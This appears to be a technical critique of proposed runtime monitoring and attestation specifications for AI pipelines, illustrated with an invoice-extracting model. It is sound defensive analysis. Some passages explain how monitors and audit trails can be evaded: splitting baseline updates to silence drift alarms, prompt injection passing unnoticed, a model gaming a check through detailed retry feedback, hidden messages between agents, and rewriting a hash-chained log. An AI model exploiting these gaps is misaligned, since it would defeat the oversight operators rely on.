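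The shorter windows are meant to solve this problem, but reporting the largest value causes false alarms. Fields derives the limit from the natural variation in 500,000-token windows. For an illustrative medical chatbot with 8,000 tokens in regular use, the limit is 0.055 nats. Noise alone comes to about 0.08 nats in a 50,000-token window, so a healthy chatbot would exceed its limit all the time. The same happens in four of Fields's five example deployments. Fields expects false alarms from the shortest window and writes that a single one should only lead to closer monitoring, but the formal rules apply the limit to the largest value. Engineers should instead give each window its own limit, calibrated on windows of the same length.

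Drift is good at revealing failures that affect most outputs. If the extractor returned "unknown" for 1% of invoices during validation and now returns it for all of them, the divergence between the two sets of answers is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Fields expects more than 1 nat from a model that keeps repeating the same phrase, and more than 0.5 from one that switches language partway through an answer.

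But token counts don't show which invoice an output came from. If the extractor swaps the results within each consecutive pair of invoices, the printing firm gets the wholesaler's amount and vice versa. Nearly every payment is wrong, but the token counts don't change and the drift is zero.

Drift can also rise when the extractor reads every invoice correctly. If the wholesaler's share of the invoices goes from 10% to 30%, the mix of payees diverges from the baseline by 0.15 nats. The contract's assumption doesn't exclude this case, because it specifies a baseline but no condition on the incoming invoices. Fields suggests calculating drift separately for each type of input. This would help with large groups, but a supplier that sends ten invoices a month produces only 250 tokens, far too few for a reliable estimate.

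Fields also claims that drift can expose a prompt injection, in which text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. According to Fields, the divergence jumps from below 0.05 nats to above 1 within one to five tokens. But five tokens make up only 0.5% of the shortest window, so even if all five are the same token, with a baseline probability of one in 20 million, they add only about 0.05 nats. If a monitor calculated the divergence for each token separately, ordinary text would trigger it too, because a model that is certain of its next word scores 3 nats if that word makes up 5% of normal text. And an attacker who gets the extractor to return another registered supplier needs no unusual tokens.

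### Adding drift across stages

Fields limits a pipeline's drift by adding the drift at each stage, but the KL divergences of the stages can sum to less than the divergence across the whole pipeline. In the earlier example, where a type of input goes from 1% to 10% to 50%, the two steps sum to 0.66 nats, while the direct divergence is 1.61 nats. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change, so half the change produces about a quarter of the divergence. If the share rises one percentage point at a time, the 49 steps sum to 0.024 nats. Total variation distance is 0.49 for both the direct change and the sum of the steps, however many there are.

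The same mistake weakens a safeguard in Fields's drift specification. An operator could silence drift alarms by repeatedly replacing the baseline with the model's current behaviour. To prevent this, Fields adds up the divergences between successive baselines and by default limits the total to three times the drift limit, which is 0.165 nats for the medical chatbot. An operator who updates the baseline one percentage point at a time could raise the share of a bad type of output from 1% to 50% and add only 0.024 nats to the total. The safeguard is meant to catch a long series of small updates, but splitting the same change into smaller updates makes the total smaller. Comparing the newest baseline with the original one would fix this.

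Another problem with adding drift along a pipeline is that each stage may produce a different kind of output. The extractor outputs a payee, an amount and a place in the document, while the payment component outputs a draft. A divergence or total variation distance between these outputs has no meaning until an engineer chooses something they have in common, such as the amount.

### Gradients, input changes and heat

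The gradient shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and training uses it to adjust the weights. A deployed extractor has fixed weights and produces its output without computing a gradient. Fields accepts that gradient stability is a training-time property, and argues only that a model with stable training is less likely to become unstable in use. Gradient stability therefore belongs in the record of a training run, since its value is the same for every invoice until someone retrains the model.

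Fields's documents also differ on what to measure. MAI-1 uses the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small disturbance in the weights grows or shrinks. *MAI-1 Conformance Test Suite* (Fields, 2026) tests the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. The exponent is negative in the healthy case, when disturbances die out, but the test suite accepts only values of zero or more. An operator who reports the exponent could therefore fail the test because the model is stable.

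Input sensitivity is the only one of the five that concerns how the model handles a particular input. Its contract is

‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖Δx‖

where Δx is a small change to the input x, and L limits how much the model f may amplify it. To estimate this during an inference, the operator can run the extractor again on slightly altered copies of the scan. Twenty copies mean twenty extra inferences, and they reveal only the largest change among the alterations tried. Covering every small alteration requires a solver, which works only for fairly small networks.

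A low L is also the wrong goal for reading invoices. The scans of "€5,016" and "€6,016" differ in a few pixels, but the correct outputs differ by €1,000. A limit on L strict enough to rule out misreadings would rule out correct readings too. An extractor that returns the same amount for every invoice would satisfy even L = 0.

For a chain, Fields multiplies the values of L, so five stages that can each double a change may together multiply it by 32. This is correct as long as each stage receives a change within the range its contract covers. If the first stage turns a change of 0.1 into 0.2 and the second stage's contract covers changes only up to 0.1, the product is not a valid limit.

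Thermal integrity concerns SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip. Heat can flip bits in SRAM and corrupt the model's weights, its intermediate results and the other measurements, so Fields treats the other measurements as invalid when the chip is too hot. MAI-1 limits the temperature, whereas CRSA-1 limits the rate of flipped bits. A temperature sensor doesn't count flipped bits, and other causes can flip them in a cool chip. Fields also bases the temperature limit partly on a standard for DDR5 SDRAM, a different kind of memory used as a computer's main memory.

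An operator can read the processor's temperature at every inference, and a high reading is a good reason to distrust the output. A normal reading shows only that the processor wasn't too hot. Models on the same processor share the risk of overheating, so three extractors that vote on an amount don't fail independently if they all run on one overheated processor.

### Support for the typical δ values

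Fields lists the typical δ values without data, which would take a very long time to collect. By the earlier rule of 3/δ, an operator needs about 3,000 independent measurements without a failure to support a δ of 10⁻³, and three million to support 10⁻⁶. For drift, each measurement is a whole window of 500,000 tokens. Three thousand separate windows contain 1.5 billion tokens, or 60 million invoices, which the office would take 500 years to receive. Overlapping windows are quicker to collect, but they share most of their tokens, so they are not independent.

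The conformance test suite doesn't fill this gap. It takes at most 100 to 300 observations of each measurement, and for drift it tests whether the average stays within the limit. About 240 observations are enough to detect a shift in the average of 0.3 standard deviations, the suite's target for drift, with a 1% risk of error in each direction. But δ concerns how often the measurement exceeds the limit. A model whose drift is usually low but exceeds the limit in one window out of ten could pass with a δ of 0.1 instead of 0.001. All of this assumes that the values are reported truthfully, which an outsider has to establish separately.

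Even a well-supported δ would apply only to the measurement. The entropy could stay above its floor in 99.99% of windows while more than 0.01% of the amounts were wrong. To use δ in the chain formula, an engineer needs the failure rate of the guarantee that the payment component relies on, but none of the five contracts mentions payees or amounts.

### Predicting a wrong output

Fields acknowledges that a healthy model can produce an incorrect output. In Fields's example of the search component and the text generator, the generator can stay within its limits for entropy, gradient stability and input sensitivity and still turn irrelevant search results into a false answer. Fields also warns in the test suite that an unsafe model can pass the tests, and that passing doesn't guarantee correct outputs.

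The measurements could still be useful if bad readings tended to come with wrong outputs. Fields gives one figure on this question, and it concerns an optional extra called drift entropy. This measures how much a model's predictions for later tokens change while it writes:

δ_t = Σ D(P_k at the start ‖ P_k after t tokens), summed over the positions k in the text

In the drift specification, Fields reports a correlation of 0.87 between drift entropy and the independently rated severity of hallucinations (invented facts). Fields says the figure comes from "empirical measurements" but doesn't specify the model, the prompts or the number of answers.

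There is good reason to doubt that the result holds generally. Suppose an agent writes a payments report that can list two suppliers in either order. Before it starts, each supplier is equally likely to come second. Once the agent has written the first name, it gives the other supplier a probability of 0.999 of coming second. This change alone adds about 2.8 nats. Fields associates more than 2 nats with severe hallucination, but the report contains no mistake. The measure also takes a lot of computation. A language model normally predicts only the next token, so the operator would have to generate many possible continuations to estimate the model's probabilities for later tokens.

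A correlation also doesn't show how many errors an alarm would catch. To work that out and estimate the checking time, the office needs two rates: the share of wrong amounts that the alarm flags and the share of correct amounts that it flags by mistake. Suppose these are 80% and 5%, and 10 of 10,000 invoices have a wrong amount. The alarm flags 8 of the wrong amounts, misses the other 2, and flags about 500 correct ones. An accountant who spends two minutes on each flagged invoice needs 17 hours to find the 8 errors, compared with 333 hours to check every invoice. That may be worth the money despite the missed errors.

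The office would also need many known errors to measure the 80%. If an alarm catches 8 out of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. At one error per 1,000 invoices, people would have to check about 100,000 invoices to collect 100 errors. The office could create faulty cases deliberately, but an alarm that works on those might miss the errors that real invoices cause.

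Direct checks of the guarantee, such as the wrapper's two lookups for parts (a) and (b), avoid most of these difficulties. Both lookups concern only the current output and invoice, so they need no baseline or window and work whatever the mix of suppliers. If the payee isn't in the register, the lookup fails even when the model's entropy and drift are normal. A lookup can still give the wrong result if the register is out of date, but a register is easier to correct than a model.

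Part (c), that the amount is the total due, remains hard to check completely, but a program can rule out some errors. The invoice from the beginning shows a subtotal of €4,180, tax of €836 and a total of €5,016. The wrapper could flag any amount if the page also shows a tax line and a larger figure equal to the amount plus the tax. This would catch the €4,180 subtotal, which could pass all five of Fields's measurements. The office could then have the accountant check only invoices with an unusual layout, no matching purchase order or high entropy on the amount.

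## How does a failed measurement block an output?

A failed measurement blocks an output only if some program holds the output until the result arrives and doesn't release it if the measurement failed. In CRSA-1, Fields allows the attestation layer to measure, record and report, but not to change a model's output or enforce anything. So a separate policy layer has to block the output, start a fallback or alert someone.

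Suppose the extractor returns a payee that isn't in the office's register of suppliers. The breach then leads to a refusal in four steps:

1. The wrapper looks up the payee, finds no match and marks part (a) of the guarantee as broken.
2. The attestation layer emits a breach event with the measurement, its value and the limit.
3. An acceptance check at the boundary with the payment component reads the result and refuses the output.
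4. The policy layer aborts the run or starts a fallback, such as giving the invoice to an accountant.

Fields calls the acceptance check a "cascade-breaking checkpoint", because it should also keep a compromised agent from passing malicious instructions down the chain. It has five parts:

- The upstream component's attestation must be within its validity horizon τ.
- The component's most recent measurements must satisfy G.
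- The run must be within its safety budget.
- The output must fit a declared schema, which lists the permitted fields and values.
- A sanitiser must convert the output to a standard form, for example by rounding numbers and removing fields that the downstream component doesn't need.

The sanitiser runs after the measurements, so the payment component receives an unmeasured output. If the sanitiser rounds €5,016.49 to €5,016, part (c) of the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers should either prove that the sanitiser preserves G or measure its output.

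Fields defines four levels of conformance, from C0, which requires only documentation, to C3. The checkpoint rule requires all five parts of the check from C1 upwards, but the definition of C1 requires only the checks on the attestation's age and the schema. Under that definition, a C1 system could record that the payee isn't in the register and still draft the payment. A buyer should ask for C2, where both passages require the full check.

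However, the schema rules at C2 are hard to meet. Fields limits each message to 32 bits of choice to leave agents little room for hidden messages. Choosing one of 1,000 suppliers takes 10 bits, and an amount of up to €100,000 in whole cents takes another 23, so the extractor exceeds the limit before it gives a page or line. Fields also permits text fields of up to 4,096 characters at this level, although five characters of ordinary text take more than 32 bits. A message that fits the schema can also name the wrong supplier.

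A measurement taken over a window of outputs can also fail too late to block the outputs that caused the failure. In the earlier entropy example, the average over 100 invoices fell below its floor at the seventeenth stock answer. The checkpoint would refuse that output, but the first 16 stock answers would already have reached the payment component. The checkpoint would then refuse correct outputs too, until enough stock answers had left the window. After such a failure, the office should take the extractor out of service and recheck the recent invoices.

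### Holding the output until the verdict

Fields allows a breach event to appear up to 100 milliseconds after the breach. A short program can draft a payment faster than that. If the payment component starts at once and stops only when it receives a breach event, it may finish the draft before the event arrives.

If no event arrives, the measurement may have passed or the monitor may have crashed, so the acceptance check should release an output only when it receives an explicit pass. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) uses this rule for agents that report a task as complete. A program outside the agent's session reads the state of the service and releases the report only after a verdict of "Fulfilled", and a failure to read the state never counts as a pass.

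At C1, Fields permits a sidecar, a separate process that receives copies of requests and responses and attests to them later. The sidecar adds no delay, but it can't block an output that has already gone downstream. It can only help the office find the problem afterwards. From C2 on, Fields requires the commitment to be ready during inference.

The waiting time depends mostly on the measurement. Fields allows 100 microseconds for the commitment and 50 for the acceptance check, while one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 to 70 milliseconds. These limits assume the measurements are already in memory. Looking up a supplier over a network may take several milliseconds, and an accountant needs two minutes. A payment can usually wait that long, but a chatbot that shows its answer word by word would have to hold back the whole answer until the check finished.

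The office can refuse an output without stopping the model, by letting the call finish and discarding the result. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the time and resources that agents use, notes that halting a model mid-call would need support from the model's provider. Discarding the result works only if the output is the component's sole effect. If the extractor could email suppliers itself, refusing its output wouldn't recall any emails it had already sent.

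Contracts about sequences of actions need a different rule. The check should block actions that lead to a "fail" verdict, and test at the end of the run whether any obligation is still open. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* ranks its verdicts from "fail" through "active" to "idle", and a refund request keeps the contract active until the agent responds. If the check blocked every action while the contract was active, it would also block that response.

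### What a pass is worth

Suppose the extractor gets 0.1% of amounts wrong, and a check detects 95% of the wrong amounts but also refuses 1% of the correct ones. For 100,000 invoices, the expected results are:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amount | 98,901 | 999 |
| Wrong amount | 5 | 95 |

About 0.005% of the accepted amounts are wrong, a twentieth of the original rate. The check rejects about 1.1% of all invoices. If ten such stages ran in sequence and rejected invoices independently, about 10% of runs would stop before the end.

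Let m be the check's miss rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The probability that the extractor produces a bad output and the check accepts it is δm, which can't exceed m. The office can therefore use m instead of δ as an upper limit on this risk, so the payment team can rely on evidence about the check even if it knows nothing about the extractor. If the register is correct, the register lookup has a miss rate of zero, so every accepted payee satisfies part (a), however bad the extractor is.

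The share of accepted outputs that are bad is a different quantity. With f for the false-alarm rate, it is

δm / (δm + (1 − δ)(1 − f))

This still depends on δ. If the extractor were always wrong, the check would accept only 5% of its outputs, but all of those would be wrong.

The miss rate is also an average over the errors that the extractor makes. Suppose the check looks for a tax line and catches every subtotal, but never notices a misplaced decimal point. If 95 of the 100 errors are subtotals and the other five are misplaced decimal points, the check's miss rate is 5%. The extractor's team then fixes the subtotals, which reduces δ from 0.001 to 0.00005. The check misses all the remaining errors, so the office still makes five bad payments per 100,000 invoices, or 20 per 400,000. Multiplying the new δ by the old miss rate would predict only one per 400,000. The office has to measure the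 miss rate again whenever the extractor changes.

False alarms can also do harm. The table shows more than ten for every real error the check catches, and an accountant who sees that pattern may start approving invoices without reading them. For this reason, Fields forbids blocking an output based on a single measurement. At C3, a monitor looks for hidden messages by comparing the model's internal values with a baseline. According to Fields, this monitor's false alarms are too frequent, so it may only record a warning.

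### Why retries are dangerous

When the check rejects an amount, running the extractor again helps if the rejection was a false alarm or the model made a rare error. But some invoices are hard for the model every time, and each retry on them gives a wrong amount another chance to pass the check.

Suppose the model gets one invoice wrong 99% of the time. On each attempt, the check accepts a wrong amount with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 and a correct one with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. An accepted amount is therefore wrong about 83% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the check has about a 46% chance of accepting an amount and a 38% chance of accepting a wrong one, up from 5% for a single attempt.

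The effect on the whole office depends on how many invoices are this hard. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 are, and the model always reads the others correctly. If the check's mistakes are also independent between attempts, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Wrong amounts accepted | Easy invoices refused | Invoices left for the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 999 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 98 |
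| 10 | 38 | 0 | 54 |

At two minutes per invoice, a single retry saves the accountant about 33 hours but lets through five more wrong amounts. The next eight retries save only another hour and a half and let through 28 more wrong amounts. The office might accept one retry for small invoices, but unlimited retries would be a bad choice. Even one retry is useless if the check is a fixed program that rejects the same correct amount every time.

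Better information can make a retry more effective. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tested this on outdated stored instructions for agents. A model told only that the instructions were outdated repaired 10% of them. Given a record of the failed contract, which identified the outdated value and its location, it repaired 78% in one round. Given a plain description of the change, it repaired 60%. The difference between 78% and 60% was not statistically significant, so the information itself may be what helps, whether or not it comes in the form of a contract.

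Detailed feedback can also help the extractor pass a check without correcting its error. If the wrapper reports that €4,180 doesn't appear on the cited line, the extractor can satisfy part (b) by citing a line that does contain €4,180, even if that amount is wrong. The invoice office should therefore check the complete guarantee again after each retry. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* similarly requires a new verification after any recovery, and records immediate success separately from success after a violation. A missed deadline still counts as missed after a recovery.

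### Fallbacks

If the office stops retrying, the simplest option is for the extractor to return no amount and send the invoice to a person. The contracts have to allow for this. Otherwise, the payment component may treat the missing amount as an error or as zero. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore defines a set of acceptable outcomes for each task, which can include a qualified refusal to answer or an escalation to someone else.

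Refusing an output is safe only if the system can wait. An invoice can stay in a queue for a day, but a moving car needs a steering command at every moment. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for control systems that can't wait. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simpler one stands by. A decision program switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the set of states from which it can recover the system, and the decision program, but not the complex controller.

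The office could use the same design with a short program that reads totals from fixed positions on the invoices of a few large suppliers. The program would handle fewer invoices than the model, but engineers could check its rules. A second language model would be a weaker fallback, because it may misread the same invoices as the first.

A fallback can also limit what a system may do without stopping it. In the care-home design of Bensalem and colleagues, when the robot's surroundings no longer match the certified conditions, the operational layer can restrict the plan, shorten the time until the next check or hand control to a person. If necessary, it puts the robot into a "minimal risk condition", a vehicle-safety term for a state such as standing still in a safe place.

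The office must also have enough capacity for its fallback. At 10,000 invoices a month, a 1.1% refusal rate gives the accountant less than four hours of work. If a drift alarm takes the extractor out of service, that rises to 333 hours a month. Unless the office had arranged for more staff or a second reader, it would then have to pay late or let people approve invoices faster than they can read them.

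### What tests of runtime systems have found

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested a rule language for blocking the actions of language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model examine its own plan. Self-examination is the least reliable of these responses, because the model that proposed the action also chooses its replacement.

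The researchers tested the rules on code-writing agents with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate of over 90%, which matches the counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent ran code without introducing the fault the instructions asked for. Of the 31 misses in the other categories, 22 involved side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing.

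The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves and let 58 run as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would catch new risks. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from 75 example cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested a robot that follows household instructions. The rules stopped it from completing any hazardous tasks, whereas without them it completed up to 79% of those in a category. One rule permits pouring only onto listed objects, so the robot may water a houseplant but not pour water onto a laptop. The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by o1 caught only 71% of the hazards. The hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios, while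 o1's rules prevented them in five. The checks took milliseconds, so the main drawbacks are the work of writing good rules and the loss of some safe tasks.

Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) includes a recovery mechanism in each contract, alongside preconditions, invariants and governance policies. Its measure of compliance allows for random outputs and for recovery after a breach. The software distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones, and its PyPI page, *agentassert abc*, describes "graduated enforcement", in which the response depends on the constraint.

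Bhardwaj proves a limit on how far an agent drifts from its contract. If behaviour drifts at a rate α and recovery removes drift at a rate γ, with γ greater than α, the expected drift is bounded by

D* = α / γ

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, because at that level recovery removes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as much drift as comes in. A limit like this suits a soft constraint such as a polite tone, where a small deviation is tolerable. Preventing a payment to the wrong supplier requires a hard limit, because later recovery may not return the money.

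In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session. Bensalem and colleagues note that agents without contracts missed these entirely, but an agent without the checks can't report a violation, so the comparison is not very informative. The detection counts also don't show how much harm the contracts prevented or how often the alarms were false. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adopts the framework to study several such agents together, without assuming that their failures are independent.

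*VeriGuard* (2025), the system that stopped nearly all attacks in its tests, does some of the work before the agent runs. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it generates a policy as program code, formally verifies the code and then enforces the policy with a lightweight monitor. Verification ensures that the code meets its written specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. For example, if it allows payments to any registered supplier, the verified policy would still allow a payment to the wrong one.

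Checks on groups of outputs can find problems that ordinary accuracy scores miss. *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI* (Ahmed, 2025) added executable contracts to models that predict how long patients will stay in hospital. Preconditions cover data quality and timing, postconditions cover the permitted outputs and the number of alerts, and invariants cover calibration and differences between patient groups. On data from several hospitals, one model had an acceptable average error, but its prediction intervals contained the true length of stay far less often than they should. Another model had well-calibrated probabilities but produced too many alerts.

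Ahmed could often fix these problems by widening the intervals, changing the alert threshold or recalibrating the model, without making the predictions less accurate. A failure of this type doesn't show that any particular patient's prediction is wrong, so the appropriate response is to suspend or adjust the model, as with the office's windowed measurements.

### Requiring a proof before each action

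The acceptance checks above apply measurements or rules that engineers chose in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi) instead requires an agent to prove that each action satisfies the contract before the action can run. The agent runs inside an execution system called the Airlock, its only route to the outside world. Finding a proof can be hard, but a small program can check it quickly, so the parties don't need to trust the agent that found it.

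In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, it can't produce a valid proof, so the Airlock refuses the booking. The same happens when it tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to another address. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack, because neither action can satisfy the contract.

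For each tool, engineers write a model of what a call can do. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in s, might pass through state s′. The agent has to prove

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′) for every s′

It must prove this for every compliant state s that is consistent with its observations. It must also prove that the model allows at least one s′. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't cover would satisfy the formula automatically, since there would be no s′ to check.

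Suppose the invoice office limits drafts and fees to €50,000 a day and has already committed €44,000. A draft for €5,016 with a fee of at most €20 brings the total to no more than €49,036, so the agent can prove it is safe. A draft for €5,990 with the same maximum fee could bring the total to €50,010, so the Airlock refuses it, even though the draft would be within the limit if the bank charged no fee. The method can therefore block safe actions when the model is conservative.

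The state may change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control step, which can wait, correct the state or end the contract. The agent's proof must cover a stated number of these steps, and the permission expires if more of them pass. In the office, suppose another program can add up to €300 to the total during each control step, but nothing during the call itself. The proof for the €5,016 draft then works for up to three steps, because the total after the call is at most €49,936. A fourth step could push it over the limit. If the call does bring the total to €49,936, waiting could also break the limit, so the next control step would have to lock out the other program or end the contract. Like the decision program in Simplex, the control step must act while a safe response is still available.

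Ciliberto and colleagues prove three main theorems:

- Once the contract has started, its constraints hold at every instant until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction. The first state satisfies the contract, and each control step or approved call passes only through states that satisfy it.
- A standard contract ends in at most one way. It can be void because the starting conditions weren't met, settled after a proof that the goal was reached, or terminated by the control step. In the travel example, settlement pays the agency €300, and termination refunds the family.
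- If the recorded state describes the world correctly and the constraints are strong enough, the system is safe in the world as well as in its records.

The first theorem holds even if the agent is malicious, but it depends on the rest of the system. The proof checker must be sound, the Airlock must run as specified, the control step must keep the contract, and the models must include everything that the tools and the outside world can do. If the bank can charge €25 when the model allows at most €20, a breach can occur even though the proof is correct.

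Ciliberto and colleagues isolate the agent so that these assumptions don't depend on it. The agent can act only through calls that the Airlock approves, and it can't influence a tool while the tool is running. If it had another route, such as its own access to the bank account, it could change the balance without a proof. The researchers have published code and proofs in the proof assistant Lean, but an office would still have to justify the assumptions for its own bank, mailbox and tools.

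Some conditions, such as hotel quality, have no useful formula. For these, the family's contract uses an "expert", a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose rating counts as the truth. If the agent resubmits the same hotel and evidence, it gets the recorded rating, so it can't keep trying until the expert makes a mistake in its favour. The invoice office could use the same rule for its acceptance check.

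The office would need an expert to check part (c), that the amount is the total due. The Airlock could then guarantee that no payment goes ahead without a recorded approval of its amount. But if the expert approves 5% of wrong amounts, the agent can produce a valid proof for each of those amounts. The office would still need to measure the expert's miss rate on real invoices for part (c).

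## What does a per-inference commitment record?

A per-inference commitment is a 32-byte hash that fixes the input, output and measurements of one inference, along with the inference before it, so that later changes can be detected. Suppose a supplier complains in June that a March payment was €836 too low. The office needs to know whether the extractor or the payment component got the amount wrong, and the team responsible for each component has a motive to edit its own log.

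A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Fields uses SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible documents than hashes. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a value that someone hands over now to fix a message they will disclose later. If the extractor's team hands over the hash of "€4,180" in March, it can't claim in June that the output was "€5,016".

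For a component's inference number t, Fields defines the commitment as

cₜ = H( H(xₜ) ∥ H(yₜ) ∥ sₜ ∥ bₜ ∥ cₜ₋₁ ∥ nₜ )

where H is SHA-256 and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| H(xₜ) | hash of the input | ties the record to one invoice without storing the invoice |
| H(yₜ) | hash of the output | fixes the payee, the amount and the place in the document |
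| sₜ | the measurements | an auditor can compare them with the contract's limits |
| bₜ | safety budget used so far | an auditor can compare it with the budget for the whole run |
| cₜ₋₁ | the component's previous commitment | fixes the order of the records |
| nₜ | nonce, a value for one-time use | prevents someone from presenting an old record as new |

The nonce works only if the person who wants a fresh record chooses it. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft proposal for signed records of single inferences, points out that a nonce from the component's own software doesn't protect against replay. An auditor who arrives a year later and never saw the nonce issued can't use it to judge freshness either.

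The formula doesn't specify how to write the measurements and the budget as bytes. If one program writes an entropy of 0.3 and another writes 0.30, they get different hashes from the same measurement. Joining fields without marking where each one ends can also hide a change, since 41 followed by 7 and 4 followed by 17 both become 417. Tsyrulnikov requires a binary encoding in which the same values always produce the same bytes. CRSA-1 needs a similar rule before two companies can check each other's records.

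### Changing the second of three records

Suppose the extractor reads three invoices and returns €900, €4,180 and €312. The second amount is the subtotal from the earlier example, and the correct total is €5,016. With c₀ as an agreed starting value, the wrapper computes:

c₁ = H( H(x₁) ∥ H(y₁) ∥ s₁ ∥ b₁ ∥ c₀ ∥ n₁ )

c₂ = H( H(x₂) ∥ H(y₂) ∥ s₂ ∥ b₂ ∥ c₁ ∥ n₂ )

c₃ = H( H(x₃) ∥ H(y₃) ∥ s₃ ∥ b₃ ∥ c₂ ∥ n₃ )

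After the supplier complains, someone on the extractor's team changes the stored y₂ to €5,016. What an auditor finds depends on how much else that person changes:

- If they change only the output, the auditor computes a new value c₂′ from the stored data, and it doesn't match the stored c₂.
- If they also replace c₂ with c₂′, the second record is consistent again. But the wrapper used the old c₂ to compute c₃, so the third record no longer matches.
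- If they replace c₃ as well, all three records match, and the auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.

Fields writes that changing one commitment invalidates all the later ones. That is correct, but anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute them. At 5 microseconds per hash, the time Fields allows, recomputing the commitments for a year's 120,000 invoices takes 0.6 seconds.

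The chain therefore protects earlier log entries only if someone else holds a recent commitment. If the payment team had kept the original c₃, it could show that the extractor's log had changed. Signing each commitment would also help, as long as the person editing the log doesn't have the signing key, but often they do. *AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026), another draft for signed inference records, notes that the party whose decision is in question frequently produced the record of it.

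### Proving that one of eight records is present

An auditor should be able to check one component without the records of all the others, so Fields gathers the commitments of a run in a Merkle tree, which reduces them to a single hash called the root. Cryptographers have long used such trees to show that a document existed at a certain time. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces that use to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991.

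Suppose a run involves eight components with the commitments k₁ to k₈. The operator builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes the commitments in pairs, so k₁₂ = H(k₁ ∥ k₂), and likewise for k₃₄, k₅₆ and k₇₈.
2. It hashes those results in pairs to get k₁₂₃₄ and k₅₆₇₈.
3. It hashes the last two together to get the root.

To prove that k₃ is in the tree, the operator supplies k₄, k₁₂ and k₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes k₃ with k₄, then hashes k₁₂ with the result, and then hashes that result with k₅₆₇₈. If the final value equals the root, k₃ was one of the eight. The proof is 96 bytes long and reveals none of the other components' inputs or outputs. A proof needs ten hashes for a tree of 1,000 records and twenty for a tree of a million.

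Fields puts the root in a signed token for the whole system. The order of the commitments affects the root, and Fields orders them so that each component comes after those that feed it. This doesn't settle the order of components that run side by side. Three extractors that vote on an amount can appear in six different orders, each with a different root, so the specification also needs a rule for ties.

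The root doesn't directly show which component fed which. An auditor can't always work this out by comparing the hash of the extractor's output with the hash of the payment component's input, because CRSA-1 puts a sanitiser between them. If the sanitiser removes a field or rounds a number, the hashes differ even though nothing went wrong. The auditor then needs the original output and a copy of the sanitiser. Fields requires the sanitiser to give the same result every time, so running it again on that output should reproduce the payment component's input.

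### Finding the contract and the verdict

The commitment formula contains no contract, model, time or verdict. Fields nevertheless tells downstream components to rely on the commitment as evidence that the upstream guarantee held. The same assumption appears in the rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call external tools. An agent must send its current commitment with each call so the tool's server can verify that the agent satisfied its contract. But the server receives only 32 bytes that look random, and a wrapper could just as easily compute a valid commitment for an inference that broke every limit.

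To check whether the extractor satisfied its contract, the server needs the measurements and the other fields of the formula. It recomputes the commitment from these, then finds the contract and compares each measurement with its limit. For parts (a) and (b) of the extractor's guarantee, the office must also add the results of its two lookups to sₜ.

Neither the "Decision Receipt" in Fields's specification for single models, MAI-1, nor AIR contains everything that an auditor would want:

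| | CRSA-1 commitment | MAI-1 receipt | AIR receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input hash | yes | no | yes |
| Output hash | yes | yes | yes |
| Model health measurements | yes | in a linked document | no |
| Model identity | no | in a linked document | yes |
| Verdict | no | yes | no |
| Time | no | yes | yes |
| Previous record | yes | no | no |
| Signature | no | yes | yes |

CRSA-1 supplies the missing items in a separate signed token, which contains the contract, the model's identity, the measured values, the budget, a nonce and a timestamp. However, Fields's list of the token's contents doesn't include the commitment. An entry in the audit log refers to both, but whoever controls the log could pair a commitment with the wrong token. If the office installed an untested model at noon, someone could attach the morning's tokens, which name the old model, to the afternoon's commitments. The nonces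 might not reveal this, because Fields allows one nonce to cover a whole period.

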